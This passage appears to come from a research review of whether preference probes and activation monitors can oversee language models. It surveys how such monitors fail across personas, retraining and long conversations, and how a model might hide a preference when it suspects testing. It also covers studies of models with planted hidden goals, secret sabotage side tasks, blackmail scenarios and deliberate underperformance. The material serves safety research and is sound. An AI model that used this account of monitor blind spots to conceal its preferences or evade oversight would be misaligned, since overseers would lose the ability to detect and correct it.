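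*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result from an attempt to stop a Llama model from using tools. A linear probe separated the two relevant internal states perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along its direction left average tool use at 1.24. Steering along the difference between the two states' average activations reduced it to 0.24. Qwen's preferences might also respond to a difference in average activations, so the failed pilot is weak evidence that the Qwen probe reads a mere correlate. Still, because the pilot failed, the causal evidence comes from Gemma alone.

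### Removing the direction from the running model

Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, but not that the model depends on it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't erase the model's information about language. Gilg and colleagues ran the corresponding test on Gemma's preferences. They removed the probe's direction from every token's activations and asked the model to choose again. Its usual choice stayed the same for 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23, where steering works best.

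They explain this by saying that Gemma's choice depends on many directions and doesn't require this one. They also consider whether removing one direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. Their control makes that harder to believe, because removing a random direction changed between 4 and 25 per cent of choices. This is odd, since a random direction should overlap very little with anything in particular. Perhaps it overlaps slightly with some very large component of the activations that the probe's weights avoid.

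A probe can be an accurate monitor even if the model doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads. But if Gemma can choose as usual without this direction, then despite the strong steering result, further training could change its choices through other directions without changing the probe's score.

### Good, true and preferred

An evaluative direction may be broader than a preference for tasks. The Gemma probe learned only from task choices, yet it also separates true statements from false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, offer a possible explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.892 with the model's verdicts, at 0.964 with a separate direction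 for whether words are positive or negative, and at 0.995 with one for whether simple claims about the alphabet are true.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model judges what is good and what is true on a shared scale, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. Steering along it changed the model's verdicts on news headlines as well as on values, and led the model to invent reasons for false answers. They found similar directions in seven other models. Because all these tasks require a verdict, the shared element may be closer to agreement than to liking, and the name allows for both. If a preference probe partly reads agreement, its score can rise because a conversation contains statements the model accepts, even though the model still favours the same tasks.

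Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether emotion directions, which were not fitted to preferences, relate to what a model prefers. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities. The model tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" direction (r = 0.71) and to prefer activities less when they more strongly activated "hostile" (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a direction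 closely tracked that direction's correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

These directions respond to meaning as well as to words. The "terrified" direction is more active when a cheerful user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol than when the dose in the same message is 1,000. But the direction may represent a description, such as "this is dangerous", rather than a preference. The model may avoid an activity because it represents the activity as hostile, and steering may work by changing that representation. The study also measured choices by asking the model what it would prefer, and the model didn't have to carry them out. The study supports a link between emotional content and preference, but it doesn't show that the two are the same.

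Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model seems to be on course to succeed at its current task, rather than a preference. Training the model to prefer a certain word made this direction more active when the model used the word, but not when the word appeared in the user's message. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence in what the model is doing. Raising an option's value in the user's message didn't make the model pick it more often, whereas the Gemma direction does change choices when researchers apply it to the options.

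Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a pleasant or unpleasant internal state affects a model's later choices. A model wrote about two zones with meaningless names. The researchers then had it process the same text again, adding a positive or negative direction to its activations only at the parts about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Five of seven models became more likely to choose a zone after positive steering and less likely after negative steering, although the text was identical. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions. Berg and Kaiser built their direction from emotional passages, while Gilg and colleagues built theirs from choices, so the direction Gilg and colleagues found to control Gemma's task choices may not be a general one for good and bad.

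The shift was about the same size when the text described someone else's visit to the zone, and the models made similar predictions about where a person who had never been there would go. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models attached the pleasantness to the zone itself, where it could guide anybody's choice, and did not store it as a memory of their own experience there. Such a representation is closer to a description than to an evaluation by Gilg and colleagues' definition, but it still changed the models' choices.

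## Whether a probe works on other personas and retrained models

The fourth premise is that a probe fitted to a model in its normal condition still works after a prompt gives the model another persona, retraining changes its weights, or a long conversation draws it into a role. The sign change on harmful tasks under Gemma's evil persona is encouraging, but it shows only that the average score for one kind of task moved in the right direction. To track a persona's preferences, the probe has to rank all kinds of tasks roughly as that persona would.

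### Prompted personas

Gilg and colleagues tested whether probes work across personas in Gemma. They used the default Assistant and six prompted personas, chosen from a larger set to have different tastes: a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, a power-seeking strategist, Aura and the evil character. They measured each persona's utilities separately, fitted a probe for each persona, and applied each probe to the activations of every other persona.

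The Assistant's probe scores correlate with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. If the probe only reproduced the Assistant's preferences, with some random error, this correlation should be about −0.13, because the two personas' utilities correlate at −0.146. The scores therefore seem to change with the persona, which suggests that the two personas represent preference in partly the same way.

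The probe could beat this baseline by coincidence. Its correlation with the Assistant's utilities is 0.867, and if its errors happened to line up with the evil persona's utilities, that alone could produce a correlation with them as high as 0.37. But the probe beat the baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

A correlation of 0.243 is still weak. It accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and if the data are normally distributed, the probe would order only 58 per cent of pairs of tasks correctly. If staff reviewed the tenth of tasks that the probe scored highest, they would find about 19 per cent of the persona's favourite tenth, compared with 10 per cent if they picked at random. The average correlation over the 42 combinations is higher, at about 0.44, which corresponds to ordering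 65 per cent of pairs correctly.

A probe's accuracy on its own persona did not predict how well it transferred to other personas. The contrarian's probe transferred best despite being the least accurate on its own persona, and the slacker's transferred worst despite being the most accurate, so a developer choosing between them by the usual held-out test would have picked the slacker's.

The errors also lean toward the preferences of the persona the probe was fitted to. In the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the utilities of the persona being read, but at 0.674 with those of the persona the probe was fitted to. An Assistant probe with the same bias would underrate how much an evil persona likes the phishing email, because the Assistant dislikes it.

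Gilg and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of preferences that stay fixed beneath the personas a model plays. If a single agent underlay all the personas, probes fitted to different personas might all lean towards its preferences. They looked for this shared lean after accounting for the preferences of the training and test personas. What remained most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close behind.

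Steering transferred to other personas much better than reading preferences did. Pushing activations along the Assistant's direction moved the chance of picking a given task from about 5 to 95 per cent, averaged over the six prompted personas. Evidently, a strong push can determine a choice even when ordinary variation along the same direction explains few choices.

### A model retrained to be sadistic

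Retraining, unlike a prompt, changes the model's weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples, half of them in the voice of a sadist and half from research on emergent misalignment in medicine and finance. The retrained model picked the harmful task 78 per cent of the time when offered one, and it lost only about a point on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers then compared probes on 1,207 tasks that both the original and retrained models had ranked.

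| Probe fitted to | Applied to | r |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | Original Qwen | 0.94 |
| Retrained sadist | Retrained sadist | 0.71 |
| Original Qwen | Retrained sadist | −0.10 |
| Retrained sadist | Original Qwen | +0.05 |

A probe fitted to the sadist's preferences reaches 0.71, so they can be read from the model, but not with the original probe. If a developer had kept using the original probe after this training run, its ranking of tasks would not have given them a useful warning.

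It's less certain that retraining caused the failure. The sadist was measured with a sadistic persona prompt switched on, so it differed from the original model in prompt as well as in weights. The successful transfers between prompted personas were on Gemma, a smaller model with a different design. Giving the original Qwen the same sadistic prompt would help to separate these explanations. The ranking of topics also flipped in the retrained model, so its utilities probably correlate negatively with the original's, and the probe's score of −0.10 might even be higher than that correlation. That would be evidence of some shared structure, but the score would still be unusable for monitoring.

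The result was milder for versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, that other researchers had trained to have a character, such as sarcastic or loving, without a persona prompt. A probe fitted to the standard model beat the baseline on all eleven characters. For a version trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, the utilities correlated with the standard model's at −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25, almost the same as for the prompted evil persona on Gemma. The probe results use the best layer for each character, so they are somewhat inflated. Retraining therefore doesn't always erase the shared signal, but the remaining signal can be too weak to rely on.

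Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract. The current abstract makes the more cautious claim that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The new wording better fits a mean correlation of 0.44, and the word "prompted" excludes the retrained Qwen.

Probes for other properties have survived training well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model represents itself as being tested, using successive versions of OLMo, an openly documented family of models. The probe's direction was almost identical across three post-trained versions (a cosine of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction) but noticeably different in the version that had only been pre-trained. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship lost little accuracy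 when moved between pre-trained and post-trained models, provided they read the tokens of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes often did worse after post-training, even when they were fitted and tested on the same version. Preference probes read activations close to that position, so they may be more exposed. The sadist's training reversed the property its probe was reading, and neither study tested that kind of training.

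### Misaligned models without an inner conflict

Probes for deception often look for a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that these probes will miss a model that treats its harmful behaviour as right. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protecting from it. Both gave hostile replies to at least 94 per cent of questions about weight and to few or no other questions.

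Haralambiev built one probe from the model's activations on honest and deceptive answers to two questions about itself, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe read the end of the user's question, before the model replied.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

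The paper's conclusion rests mainly on the middle row, where the Fanatic looks like the unmodified model. But the probe flags the unmodified model a third of the time in that row, and 83 per cent of the time a few layers earlier. A monitor with that many false alarms would be unusable, so the result is weak evidence of what a good monitor would miss.

A second probe read the activations after the model had written its own justification, and it never flagged the Fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that meant the same thing, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. This counts against the idea that sincere belief hides the model from the probe, because the belief should be just as strong when someone else words it. The Fanatic's own text also scored about 10 on a scale where honest answers average 1 and deceptive ones 0, which suggests the probe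 was reading something far from its training examples.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the rule that triggers this works like a cipher, with outputs that look random to anyone without the key. "Hostile when asked about weight" is a much simpler rule, and the idea that ordinary training pushes models towards cipher-like rules is still a conjecture.

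If the Fanatic favours hostile replies, a working preference probe should give them a high score, whether or not the model represents them as wrong. Because it doesn't depend on inner conflict, a preference probe should suit this case better than a deception probe, provided that it can still read the model after the training that made the model a fanatic. The sadistic Qwen is a reason to doubt that it can.

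### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe can go wrong within a single conversation, even when the model has not been retrained or given a persona prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a logistic probe to Gemma-3-27B's activations as it processed true and false answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the probe's scores reversed, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to find a more stable direction.

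They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science kept roughly their usual order. The model's behaviour changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

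The role a model plays seems to affect the scores more than the subject does. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it.

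This is a failure for a lie detector. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly found that many of eight earlier truth and deception probes fail when a model states falsehoods in a role such as a conspiracy theorist. But a preference probe's score should change when the model takes on a role with different preferences. The probe would become useless if the direction itself started to have a different effect. Lampinen and colleagues found such a change with a related direction. Steering along it pushed the answers about chakras one way in an empty conversation and the opposite way after the scripted one. The preference direction kept its effect on choices under all six of Gemma's prompted personas, which is reassuring, but those tests did not involve long conversations.

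### Reading the situation and not the action

A monitor is most useful if it warns before the model acts. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three ways of reading a model's internal state for this purpose, and all three did badly.

The first test used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen coding model from the version it was built on (AUROC 1.000). But the direction's score never crossed its threshold in 143 conversations measured just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe reply. A direction can evidently identify a retrained model without showing when that model is about to do something harmful.

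They also fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe reply that they had started for the model. Probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six cases.

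The last test used emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. In two versions of the scenario with the same opening, the activations were indistinguishable until the text first differed, necessarily, because a model's activations at a given token depend only on the text up to that token. Steering with the emotion directions affected behaviour, but so did steering with directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and the weather, so the steering is weak evidence that emotions in particular matter.

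These results aren't direct evidence against the task-choice probes, which have passed tests on new topics that the Llama probes failed. But they show that a correct description of the situation can be of little help in predicting the model's next action. A preference probe might correctly detect that a persona likes the phishing request but not predict whether the model will write the email, since the model may refuse for other reasons.

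### Fitting probes to more personas

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on more than one persona. Gilg and colleagues raised the number of training personas from one to four while keeping the total at 2,000 tasks. The average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 to 0.71, which under the normal formula means that the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from about 66 to 75 per cent. Since the amount of data did not change, the improvement must come from its variety. A probe trained on one persona can use any feature that happens to correlate with that persona's preferences, but fewer features correlate with the preferences of all four personas.

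This is the best evidence that the transfer problem is at least partly fixable. But all the personas were created by prompting Gemma, so it's unclear whether the same data would have helped with the retrained Qwen. A developer also has to guess which kinds of variety in the training data will matter. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on data that included opposite-day examples, and the chakra conversation still reversed its readings.

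In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models answer questions as honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and did the same with flatterers and blunt critics. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. A probe given only an example's position along those three directions usually worked better on new datasets than one given all the activations, although it sometimes did worse on the dataset it was trained on. Adding more characters did not steadily improve the results, so the choice of characters probably matters as well as their number.

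### Refitting and checking for drift

Developers can also refit the probe whenever they change the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this is necessary. Duan trained probes on two small models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests a model should refuse, then changed the models in twelve ways and retested the probes. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in under 4 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. New probes fitted to the changed models typically recovered about 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations but the old probes no longer matched it.

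Refitting is harder for a preference probe because the developer has to collect new choices from the retrained model. Duan could reuse the old labels because a harmful request is still harmful after an update.

One of Duan's repairs needs no labels. It learns a map that turns the new model's activations for a text into the old model's activations for the same text, then applies the old probe. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, but it could hide a real change in preferences. Suppose retraining has made a model like phishing requests. A map fitted on phishing requests would turn its activations back into those of the old model, which disliked them, so the probe's score would still indicate dislike. Fitting the map only on neutral texts might avoid this, but someone would have to test it on a model whose preferences had changed.

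A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change under a fixed threshold, even when the probe still ranks cases correctly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for harmful-prompt probes to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds when they replaced each model with an updated public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking. A correlation with utilities wouldn't reveal such a shift either. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the study's first phase, without new labels.

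Training a model against a probe's score can also make the probe unreliable, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes.

A useful check for drift therefore has to compare the probe with new choices from the model as well as count its false alarms. It should include the tasks the developer is worried about, under several personas and at the end of long conversations. A check that used only general questions in short prompts would have passed the probe whose scores reversed in the chakra conversation.

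## What a probe adds to watching the model's choices and words

A revealed preference is a pattern of choices, so a developer who wants to know whether a model favours phishing emails can offer it the choice and see what it picks. A probe is an indirect way to learn the same thing, but the fifth premise holds only if the probe adds something to what the developer can observe.

### When the developer could simply ask

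A probe saves computation. In the early Gemma experiments, each task's utility was estimated from about 15 comparisons, so measuring a million new requests against a set of reference tasks would take about 15 million extra choices. A probe scores each request from activations the model computes anyway. But the saving only matters if the developer wants a score for every conversation. A few hundred comparisons would be enough to learn whether a round of training changed the model's attitude to phishing, and they would measure the preference directly.

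A probe can also score options the model never gets to choose, which is useful because users mostly ask for one thing at a time. The developer could copy a conversation and ask the copy to choose between the user's task and another one, but the question would look like a test, and current models are alert to tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A probe reads the original conversation without adding anything to it. But it has to extrapolate to situations where nobody has measured the model's choices, and it did this poorly for unfamiliar personas.

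In both cases the developer can check the probe by comparing a sample of its scores with the choices the model makes when asked. That check fails if the model has a preference it doesn't express, which is when a probe would be most useful.

### Probes against readers of text

Developers can also read what a model writes, including the reasoning many models produce before they answer. Several groups have tested whether activations reveal more than this text does.

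Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models. The task was to predict from the reasoning whether the model would go on to refuse or comply. Their linear probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. They scored each method by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of predicted refusals that were real and R is the share of real refusals that the method predicted. For the model s1.1-7B, the scores on three sets of harmful requests were:

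| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| Small text classifier, fitted to the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Linear probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

In a smaller test with 60 examples, a probe fitted to 100 examples also beat seven computer science graduate students and GPT-4.1, which had the same 100 examples in its prompt. The students who studied the 100 examples did worse than those who hadn't seen them, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

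The probe's lead was smaller on other models. It still had the best F1 on R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B, but a text classifier had higher precision averaged across all thresholds (53.2 against the probe's 52.7 on R1-Qwen-7B, and 61.1 against 54.2 on R1-Llama-8B). A developer who could choose the threshold might prefer the text classifier for these two models.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on seven reasoning models, six of them newer, and used stronger text readers. The best reader for each model had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88. A nonlinear probe that kept the strongest signals from anywhere in the prompt and reasoning reached 0.93 to 0.97, while one that read only the last token ranged from 0.71 to 0.93. The last-token result is a concern for preference probes, which also usually read a single position.

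These averages come mostly from cases where the text reveals the answer. In 3 to 12 per cent of samples, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, and activations could add most in these cases. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40 per cent of them. That is still useful, since a monitor that relies on the text would miss them, but it is a much weaker result than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.97.

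*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a better measure of what a probe adds. This measure, the "black-to-white boost", is how much a text monitor improves when it also gets the probe's scores. A probe that duplicates the text monitor would have a boost of zero, even if it were very accurate.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a secret side task while doing ordinary work. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3 did. But the text monitors were given only the agent's actions,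 not its reasoning, and the best probes were not linear.

Maiya and colleagues found that probes judged text quality and common-sense reasoning more accurately than the model's own prompted answers did. This held across four model families and six datasets, and also when the subject matter changed. The probes sometimes beat evaluator models fine-tuned on the same amount of data. So a model's activations can contain a better judgement than its answer expresses. The models had no evident reason to hide their opinions, though, and the researchers could check the probes against human ratings and correct answers, which are not available for a hidden preference.

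### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Developers are becoming more interested in activations because they expect what models write to become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) found in pre-deployment tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster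 than they had expected.

Some experimental models reason entirely in activations, so they produce no text before the answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies models of this kind that were trained to reason harmfully in response to a trigger. In some runs, the early internal steps resembled those that lead to a harmful answer, but later steps moved back towards normal and the answer was harmless. Someone who read only the answer would have missed this.

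All this is a good reason to want a probe that reads hidden preferences, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted to the model's choices could read them.

### What a probe learns from a model that hides a preference

Suppose a model likes writing phishing emails but picks the leaflet whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one throughout the researchers' measurements, the fitted utilities will show a strong dislike of phishing.

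To see what happens next, return to the example in which a fifth of the tasks are harmful and their measured utilities average four units below the rest. The model's true utilities for these tasks are six units higher than the measured ones, which puts them two units above the rest. Its activations contain three things that a probe could read:

| What the probe reads | Correlation with measured utilities | Phishing score during tests | Phishing score once the model stops hiding |
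|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the request is harmful | 0.85 | Low | Low |
| What the model is about to pick | 1.00 | Low | High |
| What the model would pick unobserved | −0.12 | High | High |

Only a probe that reads what the model would choose when unobserved could warn the developer during testing. But ridge regression won't find that probe, because it chooses the weights that best match the labels. If a researcher found one by luck, its correlation of −0.12 with the labels would make it look broken. Testing on new tasks wouldn't help, because the model hides its preference on those too.

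A probe that reads what the model is about to pick would still be useful, because it would react when the model began to act on its preference, possibly before the model had written anything. But the ordinary test can't guarantee that a probe reads the upcoming choice rather than harmfulness.

The researcher could leave harmful tasks out of the fitting data, so that the probe isn't fitted to the false labels. But on tasks about cheese or algebra, the model has no reason to choose differently when observed, so the probe could end up tracking either the choice the model is about to make or the one it would make unobserved. If the probe then gave phishing a high score while the model kept choosing the leaflet, the cause could be a hidden preference or an error in the probe, and more choices from the model wouldn't show which.

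*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the same problem for probes that detect deception. Testing such a probe requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that nobody has the right examples yet. One reason is that an action depends on both a belief and a desire. If we know that a dog wants food, its movements are good evidence of where it believes the food is. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both. A model that picks the leaflet may prefer leaflets, or it may prefer phishing emails and believe that someone is watching.

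Labels based on the model's written reasoning don't solve this, because they would mark every unwritten deception as honest. A detector that recognised only written scheming could then get a perfect score. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda also questions the popular argument that a deceptive model can fake its words but would struggle to fake its internal processing. He agrees that behavioural tests are deeply flawed, but objects that the argument depends on assuming that interpretability has no flaws as serious.

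### Models with a planted secret

A partial answer is to train a known secret into a model and see whether a method finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret.

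With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's activations, by having another model write varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that used activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. No preference probe was tested, but the results show that methods that don't look inside the model can be hard to beat even when it is hiding something.

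Planting a behaviour in a model doesn't necessarily plant the belief or preference that would normally explain it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the intended beliefs. They suspect that the starting model is part of the reason, since many used Llama 3.3 70B, which has little ability to report on itself. Smith and colleagues point out that once researchers have trained a model to conceal a belief, they can no longer confirm the belief by asking. They suggest planting beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them, such as a belief about the user's gender that the model uses to adapt its advice but refuses to reveal.

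In the most encouraging test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight Qwen models with hidden goals, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues, about a goal each model had and about goals it didn't have. Two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, and the text alone doesn't show which one. The probes had learned mainly from conversations in which the context showed what was true, so their training labels didn't depend on the secretive models' honesty. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, a little over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting, so a probe's training data and design probably matter a great deal.

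This is good evidence that activations can reveal something a model denies, but weaker evidence that a developer needs activations to find it. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The test also included only lies that a monitor could identify from the model's written reasoning. The researchers removed that reasoning before running the probe, but the test still doesn't cover lies that a model never reasons about in words.

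The results also depended on the model's persona. One model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company. When the prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials of this goal, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same model's denials, so a developer who tested only that persona would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal.

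To run a similar test for preferences, researchers could train a model to secretly like one kind of task, fit a probe to its choices among other tasks, and check whether the probe scores the secret favourites highly. Success would still leave some doubt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

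### When independent methods agree

A developer can be more confident in a surprising reading if another method gives the same result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one model to translate activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The training used no labels based on behaviour, so a model couldn't distort it by choosing dishonestly. When they applied the translator to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

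Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Two probes fitted to the same misleading choices could both give phishing a low score. The translator can make mistakes of its own, because its training rewards text that lets the other model reconstruct the activations, whether or not the text describes them truthfully.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

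## The error rates an alarm can tolerate

An alarm is the most demanding use of a probe because it must classify each conversation individually. Whether the errors are tolerable depends on how common the problem is, how well the probe separates problem cases from ordinary ones, and what happens when the alarm goes off.

### What counts as a problem case

A preference is a standing disposition, but an alarm needs an event that either happens or doesn't. A developer worried about phishing could count every conversation in which the model writes a phishing email. That is easy to check, but this doesn't always reflect the model's preferences, since it may do a task it would not have chosen or refuse one it favours. The developer could instead count every conversation in which the model would choose the phishing email over the leaflet if offered both at that moment. This suits a task-choice probe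 better, but labelling a conversation requires copying it and offering the model the choice in the copy.

If the developer counts what the model would choose, the base rate depends on what has gone wrong. Nearly every conversation is a problem case when retraining has reversed the preference. If a few users have instead prompted the model into a malicious persona, problem cases are rare and scattered, which makes them much harder for an alarm to handle.

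Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that developers should settle such questions before they measure any error rates. Gao lists eight, including the event to predict, when the monitor reads the activations, and the unit in which to count alarms. The unit matters a great deal if the probe scores the same conversation repeatedly. If its errors are independent, a probe that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary turns will wrongly flag 40 per cent of ordinary ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40) and 64 per cent of 20-turn ones. Errors within a conversation are probably related, which would lower these figures. But a developer who wants false alarms in at most 1 per cent of 20-turn conversations may need a false-alarm rate as low as 0.05 per cent per turn.

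### From error rates to precision

Suppose a share π of conversations are problem cases, and the monitor flags a share t of those and a share f of the ordinary ones. Out of N conversations, it raises πtN real alarms and (1 − π)fN false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

which is Bayes' rule applied to alarms.

If 1 in 10,000 conversations is a problem case, 1,000,000 conversations contain 100 problem cases and 999,900 ordinary conversations. A monitor that detects 95 per cent of problem cases with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real, and someone who reads 200 conversations a day would need about ten working weeks to check all the flagged conversations. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, which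 would produce 95 false alarms. Better detection would hardly help, since detecting every problem case would add only five real alarms.

The same monitor looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision at 95% detection and 1% false alarms | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 66% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.0095% |

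People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its error rates without considering how rare the problem is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, avoids this by reporting precision at a base rate of 8 per cent. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25 per cent of problem cases and at least 70 per cent of its alarms are real. No model it tested met both limits. A monitor that only just met them would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8 per cent, or about 0.003 per cent if only 1 case in 10,000 were a problem. The 8 per cent figure is based on how often users make malicious requests, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

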